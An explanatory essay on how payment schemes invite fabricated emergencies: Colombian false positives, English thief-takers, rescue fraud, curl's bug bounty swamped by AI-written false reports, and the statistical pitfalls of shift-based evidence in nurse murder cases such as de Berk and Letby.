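DigitalMint learned about Martino's conduct only in April 2025, when the Justice Department told the company it was investigating him. The company had run background checks, and prosecutors did not allege that it knew what he was doing. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that, in the chat his employer and the hospitality company could see, Martino pleaded that the client was losing money, while he privately told the attackers to keep refusing its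 offers.

DigitalMint now requires its negotiators to use platforms that it can log and audit, and one of its founders oversees every negotiation, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. The logs would not have captured Martino's private messages, which he sent through the attackers' own platform. But a founder who follows every case might notice if one negotiator's clients keep paying close to their insurance limits.

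Nepal had warnings of rescue fraud years before anyone was charged. In 2018 Traveller Assist, which said it acted for three insurers, claimed that 35% of that year's 1,600 helicopter rescues were fraudulent. Traveller Assist had an interest in a high figure. The government responded by investigating it for "harassing Nepali companies". Reporting by The Kathmandu Post and by Annabel Symington of the news agency AFP added to the pressure on the government. *Everest Rescue Scams Expose Corruption Across Nepal* (2018) describes Symington's work. A government committee then documented widespread fraud in a 700-page report and recommended prosecutions, but the police did not pursue them.

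The Central Investigation Bureau reopened the file after a citizens' group complained in September 2025, and two Canadian trekkers came forward later that year. The investigation took about three months once it began in earnest. By then, missing records had made the older cases hard to prosecute, according to Onlinekhabar.

The bureau's chief, Manoj Kumar KC, said the scheme survived because punishment was lax. The tourism ministry has promised a computer system that links each trekker's registration to any rescue request and insurance claim. The 2018 committee had recommended that helicopter companies, hospitals, tour operators and insurers report the details of rescue flights and treatment to the authorities, but nobody enforced the recommendation.

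## What happens when the payment changes: experiments and natural comparisons

Nepali trekking companies earned a commission when a client flew out, and the volunteers near Ragusa earned more when they attended more calls. Case records can't show that these payments caused the fraud. The records cover the people who got caught and contain little about honest colleagues who worked under the same rules. They also can't show what the culprits would have done if they had been paid differently.

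A change in payment provides some of the missing evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thwarted burglaries at a warehouse rise from 10 a year to 16 after the owner introduces a bonus for thwarting them. The bonus may be responsible, or burglars may have become more active. If thwarted burglaries at a similar warehouse without a bonus rose from 10 to 13 over the same period, the bonus probably accounts for about three of the extra six. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the bonus, thwarted burglaries would have changed by the same amount at both warehouses. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the numbers at the two warehouses changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

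The comparison doesn't show how the extra burglaries came about. Guards might have opened doors, or they might have stayed awake and stopped real burglars they would have missed before.

### Colombian soldiers rewarded for bodies

In the 2000s, Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The soldiers committed murder and also fabricated the danger they claimed to have removed.

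Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 after promising to fight the guerrillas harder, and the army soon began to reward killings more generously. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret directive of November 2005 that set payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some collected them. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders and any number for ordinary fighters. Soldiers didn't need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards.

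Other rewards were informal. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays. Commanders also gave medals, promotions and praise. In 2026 a retired general who had led the army's 7th Brigade confirmed issuing a hundred commendations for irregular killings, according to Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026).

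The government withdrew the rewards after 2008, when the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong incentives. The table gives the average number of incidents per municipality per year.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as rebels | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
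| Real rebels killed | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |

Murders of civilians became 13 times as frequent, while killings of real rebels hardly changed. If the civilians had died by accident in heavier fighting, both figures should have risen. But peace talks had also collapsed, the guerrillas retreated to more remote areas, and the army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. A national before-and-after count can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effects of these other changes.

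### Colonels, generals and local courts

The army expanded faster than it could produce generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. A colonel had more to gain from a high body count than a general did, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. Acemoglu and colleagues extended the multitask model to soldiers who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or murdering civilians. The extended model predicts that rewards increase murders most under officers who care most about promotion, and in places where the courts are least likely to expose a false report.

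To test this, they compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. For each, they calculated the share of local brigades commanded by a colonel. They measured the weakness of the courts by the share of complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned court officials.

Both predictions held. During the reward years, murders of civilians rose more where colonels commanded and where courts were weak. These places had shown no unusual rise in 2002, and the differences had disappeared by 2009. The result for courts is also good evidence that the deaths were not accidental. Weak courts were associated with more murdered civilians but not with more dead rebels, which makes sense if they made it safer to lie about who had been killed without making guerrillas easier to find.

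The effects were modest. The data include 750 incidents, in which 1,181 civilians died. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate how many incidents there would have been if generals had led every brigade, or if no municipality had had complaints against its court officials.

| Change | Fewer incidents | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | 52 (7%) | 72 (6%) |
| No complaints against court officials | 76 (10%) | 112 (9%) |

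If incidents had continued at their earlier rate, these municipalities would have had about 54 between 2003 and 2008, but they had about 700. Neither the colonels nor the courts explain more than a small part of that rise, most of which was common to the whole country. The rewards may well have caused the rise, but comparing municipalities can't show that, because any effect that was the same everywhere drops out of the comparison.

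The paper states that its estimates are not causal. The result for colonels is the less robust of the two. It shrinks by 30 to 50% when the calculation allows each municipality its own trend, and in some versions it is then too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Colonels also led less than 1% of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the evidence about them comes almost entirely from later years.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the share of brigades led by colonels roughly doubled after 2008, just as the murders almost stopped. This is a good answer to the idea that colonels were simply worse than generals at controlling their troops, whatever the rewards. But it doesn't show that withdrawing the rewards ended the murders, because the government also dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors at about the same time. In terms of the night guard example, the reward fell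 while the chance of detection and the penalty rose.

The same problem affects the most striking individual case, the 11th Brigade. Under one colonel, the brigade had targets for killings, and one of his subordinates later confessed to 57 false positives. When a general took over, reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60. The general had less to gain from a high count, but he also investigated the reports and dismissed the subordinate.

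The rewards did not visibly improve security. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not noticeably fall, and complaints about the courts grew relative to other places. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that officers with something to hide had a reason to weaken the courts, and they cite cases of officers obstructing or corrupting them. If so, a reward can also damage the checks meant to prevent its abuse.

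### The tribunal's count

Acemoglu and colleagues used records from a Jesuit research centre, which listed 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. The true number is far higher. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created after Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, put it at 6,402 in 2021 and raised it to 7,837 in April 2026, according to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026). El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that the tribunal added another 124 in November, bringing the total to 7,961. Part of the increase comes from counting more years, because the 2021 figure covered 2002 to 2008 and the latest covers 1990 to 2016. The tribunal has also warned of perhaps 21,000 further cases with unidentified victims.

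The tribunal has established the circumstances of a smaller number of deaths. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) gives 2,702 between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The timing matches the Jesuit records. But those records omit most of the victims, and if they omit a larger share in some kinds of municipality than in others, the comparisons could be wrong in either direction.

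In the same decision, the tribunal named ten retired generals as bearing the greatest responsibility for the killings between 2005 and 2008. One was Mario Montoya, who commanded the army from 2006 to 2008. According to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026), the tribunal found that he had entrenched an unofficial policy of using body counts as the main measure of success. Montoya and two others had repeatedly refused to accept responsibility, so the tribunal sent their cases for adversarial proceedings.

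The comparison of ranks therefore doesn't show that generals were innocent. It compares brigade commanders, while the tribunal was judging the people above them. If generals at the top pressed every brigade for bodies, putting a general instead of a colonel in charge of a brigade would make only a modest difference, which is what Acemoglu and colleagues estimated.

### Blood money in England

For more than a century, England offered rewards for convicting criminals. An Act of 1692 set a £40 reward for those who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber, and later laws extended it to cover burglary and other offences. At times the Crown added £100 for robberies in and around London. Even £40 was more than a London labourer earned in a year. Because robbers could hang, people called the reward "blood money".

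There was no regular police force, and private thief-takers made a business of collecting these rewards. Stephen McDaniel led a gang of them in London. In 1754 one of his associates persuaded two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob a man on the road near Deptford. The victim was a member of the gang, and other members arrested the robbers. A court in Maidstone convicted them. But Joseph Cox, a high constable in Kent, had become suspicious and obtained a confession from the associate who had recruited the two men. He arrested the rest of the gang after the trial.

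The "victim" was part of the plan and had never been in danger, but the gang was ready to see the two recruits hanged. An earlier target, Joshua Kidden, had been hanged for a robbery that never took place. A court sentenced the gang's leading members to stand in the pillory, where a crowd killed one of them.

Parliament kept the rewards for another 64 years. In 1816 a new scandal exposed officers who had set up crimes. George Vaughan, of the Bow Street patrol in London, had arranged for several young men to break into a house so that he could arrest them. Other men had hired poor labourers to make counterfeit coins and then turned the labourers in. In 1818 Parliament abolished the fixed rewards and instead allowed courts to pay prosecutors and witnesses for their expenses, time and trouble. The salvage convention later took a similar approach to some failed rescues, allowing rescuers to recover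 their expenses.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of abolishing the rewards. Contemporaries recorded a successful staged robbery as a real one, so there is no count of staged crimes before 1818 to compare with a later one. Convictions are a poor substitute because prosecutions were already rising after the Napoleonic Wars, when thousands of soldiers came home to look for work. The new law also made it cheaper for genuine victims to prosecute, which could have increased convictions even as thief-takers lost interest. And it applied throughout the country at once, so no district kept the old rewards for comparison.

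Historians could still make a partial comparison, because not every crime carried a reward. If thief-takers had been staging many burglaries, prosecutions for burglary should have fallen after 1818 relative to prosecutions for similar thefts that had never carried the £40 reward. A drop in cases where the same few witnesses kept appearing would be stronger evidence. Even then, some of the fall could have come from thief-takers no longer pursuing real burglars.

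The episode is therefore good evidence that fixed rewards attracted people who staged crimes, and that Parliament eventually thought the rewards weren't worth keeping. It doesn't show how many innocent or entrapped people the change saved.

### Fewer firefighters in Portugal

People in southern Europe often suspect a "fire industry", in which those who earn money from putting out fires have an interest in starting them. If that were a major cause of fires, we might expect places that lost many of their firefighters to have fewer fires afterwards.

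*Forest Fires in Portugal* (Matos, 2020), a master's thesis at the Nova School of Business and Economics, tested what happened after the number of Portuguese firefighters fell sharply in 2007. About 30% of municipalities lost more than a fifth of their firefighters that year, compared with about 10% in most years. The thesis compared these municipalities with the rest from 2001 to 2009, controlling for weather, unemployment and forest type.

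Fires became more frequent in places that firefighters had left, relative to other places. The difference was about 0.1 fires per municipality per day, counting only fires that burned more than 100 square metres. Matos suggests that firefighters prevent fires as well as fighting them. The increase is evidence against the idea that firefighters in general are a large source of fires.

The evidence is weak, however. Matos repeated the calculation as if the fall had happened in 2006. Counting a year before the fall as an affected year should have made the effect smaller, but it was slightly larger, at 0.114 instead of 0.105. This suggests that the two groups of municipalities had begun to diverge before the firefighters left. The method also requires the groups to have followed similar trends in earlier years, and they had not. In a separate analysis covering 2001 to 2015, Matos found no clear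 relationship between the density of firefighters and the number of fires.

The lowest number of fires recorded for any municipality on any day is one, so the thesis apparently left out days without a fire. It can therefore show whether the number of fires rose on days that had at least one, but not whether fires broke out on more days. It also doesn't explain why the number of firefighters fell. If some municipalities had only removed inactive volunteers from their lists, little would have changed at the fire stations.

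Even a perfect version of this study would not rule out firefighters who light fires for money. Suppose that 100 firefighters prevent 20 fires a year and one of them lights five. Without all 100, the area would have 15 more fires a year, so comparing the totals would not reveal the arsonist. The study also concerns a change in the number of firefighters, not in how they were paid. Those who kept their jobs in 2007 had the same reason as before to want more call-outs, and those who lost their jobs might have wanted a bad fire season so that they would be rehired.

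Matos did find more fires where unemployment was higher, which fits the old stories of men lighting fires to get work but fits other explanations, such as poverty or neglected land, equally well. No published study seems to have repeated the 2007 comparison or tried a better test, which would compare fires before and after a change from pay per call-out to pay per shift.

### Experts who diagnose and repair

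Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule that employers should never offer performance pay when one person both diagnoses and cures the problem. Colombian soldiers did both, since they decided who was a guerrilla and collected the reward for killing him. Mechanics and dentists also diagnose the problems they are paid to fix, and researchers can experiment on them much more easily.

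For *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) sent undercover customers to computer repair shops in Austria. "Credence goods" are services whose buyers can't easily tell, even afterwards, whether they needed them. The researchers had put the same fault, a damaged memory module, in each computer, so they knew what an honest repair would involve. Some customers mentioned that an insurer would reimburse the bill.

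Customers who said nothing about insurance paid about €70 on average for a computer repair. Those who mentioned it paid over 80% more, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for more time than they had worked. Because the computers were the same and the researchers controlled what the customers said, the difference is strong evidence that mentioning insurance raised the bills.

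The shops had an incentive to charge more in both groups, but insurance changed how closely they expected anyone to look at the bill. In the researchers' survey, repair shops mostly explained the difference by saying that insured customers care less about cost. The experiment therefore tests the condition that the payer doesn't check.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who did not need treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, in effect a no-fault control. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended unnecessary treatment. Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes or been unusually cautious, so 28% is not a rate of fraud.

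The differences between dentists are more informative. Dentists with short waiting times, who probably had appointments to fill, recommended unnecessary treatment more often. Honest errors shouldn't depend on how busy a dentist is, although less busy dentists may also be less skilled. The researchers couldn't assign waiting times at random, but they could vary how wealthy the patient appeared. When he asked for no special explanation and showed no special knowledge, dentists recommended less unnecessary treatment if he looked wealthier.

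Both experiments measured invented problems. A shop that replaces a working part has made up a fault, and a dentist who drills a healthy tooth also does some harm, but neither experiment shows anyone secretly breaking another part or damaging a tooth to have something to fix. People willing to exaggerate a problem may be unwilling to cause one. In the guard's inequality, harm to the victim carries more weight when the problem is real. Researchers can hardly test for this with human rescuers, since no ethics committee would let them pay fire crews per fire to find out whether the crews would start any.

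### The bounty for flaws in curl

Software projects sometimes pay a "bug bounty" to people who report security flaws. One such project was curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 and early 2026, its volunteers had to sort through a large number of reports of flaws that didn't exist, many of them written with AI. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the payments in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project concluded the payments had made it too tempting to invent flaws.

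An invented flaw is a fabricated danger if the person reporting it knows it is false, but many of these reporters may not have known. Someone who asks an AI system for flaws and forwards the answer unread can hope for a payment without knowing whether the flaw is real, and producing the report takes him almost no effort. In the terms used for the guard, c had fallen close to zero, so even a tiny chance of success made a report worth sending. A reporter could have manufactured a danger this way only by first getting a flaw into curl.

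Soon after the payments stopped, by Stenberg's account, worthless AI reports gave way to "high quality chaos", beginning perhaps in March 2026. The reports had improved but were still a burden. People evidently kept looking for flaws without being paid by curl, perhaps for the credit of finding one.

When the project stopped paying bounties, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub, where programmers share code. Any improvement in the reports while the project used GitHub could have come from the new platform rather than from the end of the bounty. Stenberg soon decided that the move had been a mistake, and in February 2026 he announced in *curl security moves again* that the project was going back to HackerOne.

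AI systems were also getting better at finding real flaws. Some AI-assisted reports had been useful even before the bounty ended, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. The post adds that Anthropic later offered open-source projects access to its latest model. A person who would have sent curl an imaginary flaw in 2025 might have sent a real one in 2026 with the same motives.

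Comparing curl with projects that kept their bounties could help separate these explanations. If false reports to those projects declined as quickly as they did at curl, better AI would be the likelier cause. If those projects were still receiving many reports of invented flaws while curl was not, the end of curl's payments would be the likelier cause.

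## Finding a culprit from incident counts: the statistics and the wrongful convictions

A change in payment may suggest that someone is causing emergencies, but it doesn't identify the person. Employers who already suspect someone often compare incident rates, as the fire service near Ragusa did when one squad had 120 call-outs and others had about 40.

The investigator lists the emergencies and who was on duty for each, then works out how surprising the overlap is. Suppose a hospital ward has 300 shifts, ten of them with an emergency. If emergencies fall on shifts at random, a nurse who works 60 of the shifts would be there for two of the ten on average, and the chance that she would be there for seven or more is about one in 1,500. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work.

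If a nurse really was present at seven of the ten emergencies, that is evidence against her. How strong it is depends on how many other nurses might have had such a run and on how the emergencies got onto the list.

### One guilty nurse in 100,000

Suppose one of a country's 100,000 nurses secretly causes emergencies. Investigators search every nurse's record for a pattern that is certain to appear in the guilty nurse's record but appears by chance in only one in 10,000 innocent nurses' records. They find the guilty nurse and about ten innocent ones. A nurse whose record fits the pattern is therefore about ten times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

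Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer. Before anyone looks at a nurse's record, the odds that she is guilty are 1 to 99,999. The pattern is 10,000 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent, so the odds become about 1 to 10.

Suppose a laboratory then finds an unprescribed drug in one of her patients, and this is 1,000 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent. The odds that she is guilty are now about 100 to 1. But if the laboratory called an ambiguous result suspicious because it had heard about her record, the investigators are counting that record twice.

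The real starting odds that a given health worker is a killer may be even lower. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, estimate perhaps a dozen proven cases a year among many millions of health workers worldwide. They put the chance that any particular health worker is a killer at about one in millions. Undetected killers would make the true chance higher. The chance is also higher for a nurse whom a colleague has seen injecting something unprescribed, because she was not suspected on her figures alone.

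### Lucia de Berk and one in 342 million

In 2001 a child died suddenly in the care of Lucia de Berk, a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had been gossiping for months about her troubled childhood and striking personality. Hospital officials reviewed other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts and decided several were suspicious. Investigators then found more at other hospitals where she had worked.

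Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, analysed the rosters of three wards for the prosecution.

| | Children's hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

He assumed that an incident was equally likely in every shift, whoever was working, and that one incident did not affect the chance of another. The chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall in her shifts was then about one in nine million. According to Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, he then multiplied that chance by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such a run. This gave about one in 335,000. He multiplied that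 by the chances for the other two wards, about one in 73 and one in 14, to get one in 342 million.

Elffers told the court that this did not prove murder, and that de Berk might, for example, have worked harder shifts than her colleagues. In 2003 the court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven.

### Incidents that look suspicious because the suspect was there

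*Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that several medical experts called incidents inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, because de Berk had been present. Staff left out other events because those seemed to have an explanation. Staff first attributed one event to her, but it stopped counting as an incident after it turned out to have happened while she was on holiday. A list compiled this way will overlap with the suspect's shifts even if she is innocent.

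A few unrecorded incidents would greatly change the odds. The hospital recorded no incidents on the ward in the 887 shifts that de Berk didn't work. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) calculated how the chance of so many incidents falling in her shifts by coincidence would change if staff had forgotten some in the other shifts. With one forgotten incident, the chance rises from one in nine million to one in 1.1 million. With four it is one in 30,000, and with eight it is one in 1,900.

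The hospital also gave investigators a misleading history. Elffers assumed that the ward had had far more incidents than normal. It had had none the year before, but even more than eight the year before that, when it had a different name. The hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

Honest reviewers can still produce a biased list of suspicious deaths. Green and colleagues imagine a ward where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year after a new nurse arrives, for reasons unconnected with her. Reviewers who didn't know about her would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, so the count would go from 10 to 20. Reviewers who did know might call 5% suspicious before she came and 15% afterwards. The count would then rise sixfold, from 5 to 30, although deaths had only doubled.

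### Busier shifts and sicker patients

Emergencies are more common at some times than others, and nurses' shifts aren't random. Suppose a ward has one morning shift and two later shifts each day for 100 days, with emergencies in one morning shift in five and one later shift in 20. A nurse who works 40 mornings and ten later shifts can expect an emergency in 17% of her shifts, compared with about 9% of the shifts she doesn't work. She looks about twice as dangerous as her colleagues, even though she has done nothing wrong.

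Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when more nurses were on duty. They add that a conscientious nurse may check her patients more often and so discover deaths that a lazier colleague would have left for the next shift to find. De Berk had received good evaluations and taken on harder tasks. At about the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

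An investigator can allow for the time of day by comparing mornings with mornings, but it is harder to allow for a cause nobody has thought of. When deaths rose on a neonatal ward in England, people suspected a member of staff until a statistician worked out when the rise had begun. A doctor recognised the date as the day the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier.

### Searching for the worst record

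If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more. The chance that a particular day chosen beforehand will have that many is less than 1%. Similarly, a hospital that looks for the nurse with the most emergencies will always find one, and a company that compares thousands of copies of an AI agent will always find one with the worst record.

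Elffers multiplied by 27 to allow for this, but Meester and colleagues point out that the choice of 27 was arbitrary. A suspicious run on any other ward would also have attracted attention. If he had allowed for 100,000 nurses across the country, the chance for the children's hospital would have been about one in 90.

The deeper problem is that Elffers tested the suspicion against de Berk using the same children's hospital incidents that had raised it. Meester and colleagues suggest using only the data from the Red Cross wards. This is fairer, but some bias remains, because investigators examined those wards when she was already the prime suspect.

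### Multiplying probabilities

At Sally Clark's 1999 trial in England for murdering her two baby sons, the paediatrician Roy Meadow started from a study's estimate that one baby in 8,543 would die of sudden infant death syndrome. He squared this to get a chance of one in 73 million for two such deaths in a family. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home, so a natural cause that killed one may also threaten the other. If the risk for the second baby were, hypothetically, one in 100, the chance of two deaths would be one in 854,300.

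Elffers made a different mistake. He multiplied the p-values from separate wards and treated the product as a p-value, which it is not, even when the wards' results are independent. On any one ward, a nurse with an average number of incidents has about a 50% chance of seeing at least that many. If she had worked on 20 such wards, Elffers' method would give her a figure of about one in a million.

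The statistician Ronald Fisher's standard correction for this, applied to Elffers' three figures, gives about one in 1.6 million. In *Statistical Issues*, Gill and colleagues put the result at one in a thousand, but Elffers' figures don't support that. Correcting the multiplication makes the result over 200 times less extreme but still very unlikely, so the case against his figure depends more on the quality of the data and on his assumption that all nurses and shifts were alike.

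### The chance of coincidence and the chance of innocence

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the chance of so many deaths if a nurse is innocent as the chance that she is innocent given so many deaths. The two can differ, just as most dogs have four legs but most four-legged animals are not dogs.

The jurors at Clark's trial could easily have mistaken one in 73 million for the chance that she was innocent. They needed to compare the chance of two natural deaths with the chance that a mother would murder two babies, which is also very small. Suppose, using invented figures, that one family in a million loses two babies to unexplained natural causes and one in five million loses two to murder. Then five out of six families with two such deaths would be innocent, even though two natural deaths in one family are very rare.

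The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results that might have pointed to a natural cause for one of the deaths. According to Chance's *P-values*, the courts did not recognise until this second appeal that the statistic might have misled the jury.

De Berk's judges may have made the same mistake. In 2003 they wrote that Elffers' calculations made it "extremely improbable" that she had experienced all the incidents by coincidence. Meester and colleagues found this wording ambiguous, but they say that the appeal court certainly committed the fallacy while questioning two of them, who were expert witnesses for the defence.

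### How de Berk was cleared

The appeal judges wrote that no statistical calculation had played a part in their verdict, but they still reasoned from probability. They required convincing proof of only one or two murders, and treated the others as proved partly because so many incidents in one nurse's shifts seemed too unlikely to be chance.

The conviction therefore depended heavily on toxicological evidence about one child. Metta de Noo, a doctor whose sister-in-law was the hospital's chief paediatrician, came to doubt the medical evidence. She and her brother, the philosopher Ton Derksen, examined the records and campaigned for a retrial. Statisticians joined them and published new analyses.

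| Analysis | Chance of so many incidents |
|---|---|
| Elffers | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards pooled, every nurse alike (Gill and colleagues, 2010) | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Red Cross wards only, pooled (Meester and colleagues) | 1 in 260 |
| Red Cross wards only, kept separate (Meester and colleagues) | 1 in 45 |
| All three wards pooled, nurses allowed to differ (Gill and colleagues, 2010) | 1 in 49 |
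| Highest estimate (Green and colleagues) | 1 in 25 |

The fifth row uses the same data as the second. The only change is to let some nurses have higher rates of incidents than others for innocent reasons, such as being quicker to call a doctor. An innocent nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would see 3.13 incidents on average, and the model gives her chance of seeing 14 or more as

(3.13 ÷ 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021

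That is about one in 49. Among 27 such nurses, the chance that at least one had a record as bad as hers would be 43%.

The model assumes large differences between nurses. If you picked two at random, there would be a two-in-three chance that one had at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured how much nurses differ, so one in 49 isn't the correct answer either. Richard Gill, a statistician who gave evidence to the committee that considered reopening the case, co-wrote all the reanalyses in the table, so they are not independent. But the range of their results shows how much the answer depended on assumptions that the court never tested.

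New medical evidence undermined the toxicology, and in 2010 a court acquitted de Berk. The judges said medical errors had shortened patients' lives, and praised the nurses, including de Berk, for trying to save them.

### Jane Bolding and Kristen Gilbert

An American judge had been more sceptical in 1988. Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse in Maryland, had been the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, saying the state had at most "placed [Bolding] at the scene". Another judge had already excluded her confession, which detectives had obtained illegally during a 23-hour interrogation. The acquittal doesn't explain the 57 arrests, but it shows a court can take such a number seriously and still require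 proof of a crime.

Statistics did help in the case of Kristen Gilbert, a nurse at a veterans' hospital in Northampton, Massachusetts. In the mid-1990s, colleagues began to suspect her of injecting patients with epinephrine, a heart stimulant. *Murderous nurse*, a teaching exercise based on the case, reports that patients died in 40 of the 257 eight-hour shifts that Gilbert worked (16%) and in 34 of the 1,384 that she did not (2.5%).

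The grand jury that decided whether to charge Gilbert heard this analysis, but the judge excluded it from her trial. Prosecutors relied on medical evidence and on colleagues who had noticed epinephrine going missing. In 2001 the jury convicted her of four murders. The prosecution said she wanted attention, including from her boyfriend, a hospital police officer who had to attend emergencies.

Popular accounts use a weaker figure. Oxygen, an American crime channel, repeats a newspaper report that Gilbert was on duty for almost half of the ward's 350 deaths in seven years, which was supposedly almost impossible by coincidence. Someone who works five of the week's 21 shifts would expect to be there for about a quarter of the deaths, so half is high. But we can't tell from this figure alone how many shifts she worked or whether patients tended to die at those times.

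### The Lucy Letby shift chart

Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. She says she is innocent. At her first trial, the prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious events and the nurses on duty for each. Letby was the only one present for all 25.

Critics say the chart left out events that would have weakened the pattern. The Justice Gap, a British legal magazine, quotes the statistician John O'Quigley as saying the chart shows only that "when the suspected nurse was on duty – she was on duty". The magazine also reports that Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for *Private Eye*, counted at least 35 deaths or non-fatal collapses that he thought the chart should have included. He wrote that ten other babies had died when Letby was not on duty.

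The prosecution used the chart to show who had the opportunity to commit the alleged crimes, and did not give the jury a probability like Elffers'. To argue that crimes had occurred, it relied on other evidence, including expert opinion on how someone had harmed the babies, blood tests that suggested insulin poisoning, doctors' testimony and notes Letby had written. Dewi Evans, the prosecution's main medical expert, has said that he identified suspicious events from the medical records without knowing who was on duty.

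If he did, that answers part of the charge of circular reasoning. Critics reply that doctors who already suspected Letby had helped choose which cases the police examined. Supporters of the convictions also note that deaths fell after the hospital moved her off the unit, but the hospital stopped admitting the most premature babies around the same time.

The main dispute is therefore over the medical evidence. If experts can show without the roster that someone attacked these babies, the chart helps identify who could have done it, and events that weren't attacks matter much less. If they can't, the chart can't show it either, because it is based on the assumption that the 25 events were suspicious. In 2025 an international panel of doctors working with Letby's lawyers said it had found no medical evidence of murder, but the prosecution's experts disagree.

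The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024, and the convictions still stand. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to that court, is reviewing them. It instructed London's Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the case, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August 2026. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at the trial. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that her lawyers asked for an urgent review in November, citing reported safety concerns about the clinical work of another prosecution expert, Peter Hindmarsh, and alleged failures to disclose evidence.

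A public inquiry reported in September 2026 that there had been a "complete failure" to protect the babies and that the hospital could have prevented some of the killings, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. This doesn't settle the argument about the chart, because the inquiry examined how the hospital responded, not whether Letby was guilty. The Royal Statistical Society at first wrongly suggested in its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* that the inquiry would look at the use of statistics in trials, but later corrected the statement.

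### Blind reviewers and complete lists

One of the eight recommendations in the report by Green and colleagues is to keep experts "blind" to anything they don't need for their own task. A lead investigator knows the whole case, but the pathologists and toxicologists who judge each death learn whether the suspect was on duty only after recording their conclusions.

Some American forensic pathologists object that any detail of a case might be medically relevant. Green and colleagues reply that the court will consider the suspicion against the nurse anyway, so that suspicion counts twice if the pathologist has already used it to call a death a homicide.

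Green and colleagues also recommend that a panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital guide the investigation. Managers know the ward best, but they may find it easier to blame one nurse than their own staffing cuts. Green and colleagues want a qualified statistician to do the analysis and to report the size of the difference as well as its p-value.

They don't separately recommend including every incident, but their advice to compare like with like requires it. Investigators should define an emergency before opening the records and apply that definition to every shift, whether or not the suspect was there. Blind reviewers can't correct the list if someone has already removed emergencies from her colleagues' shifts.

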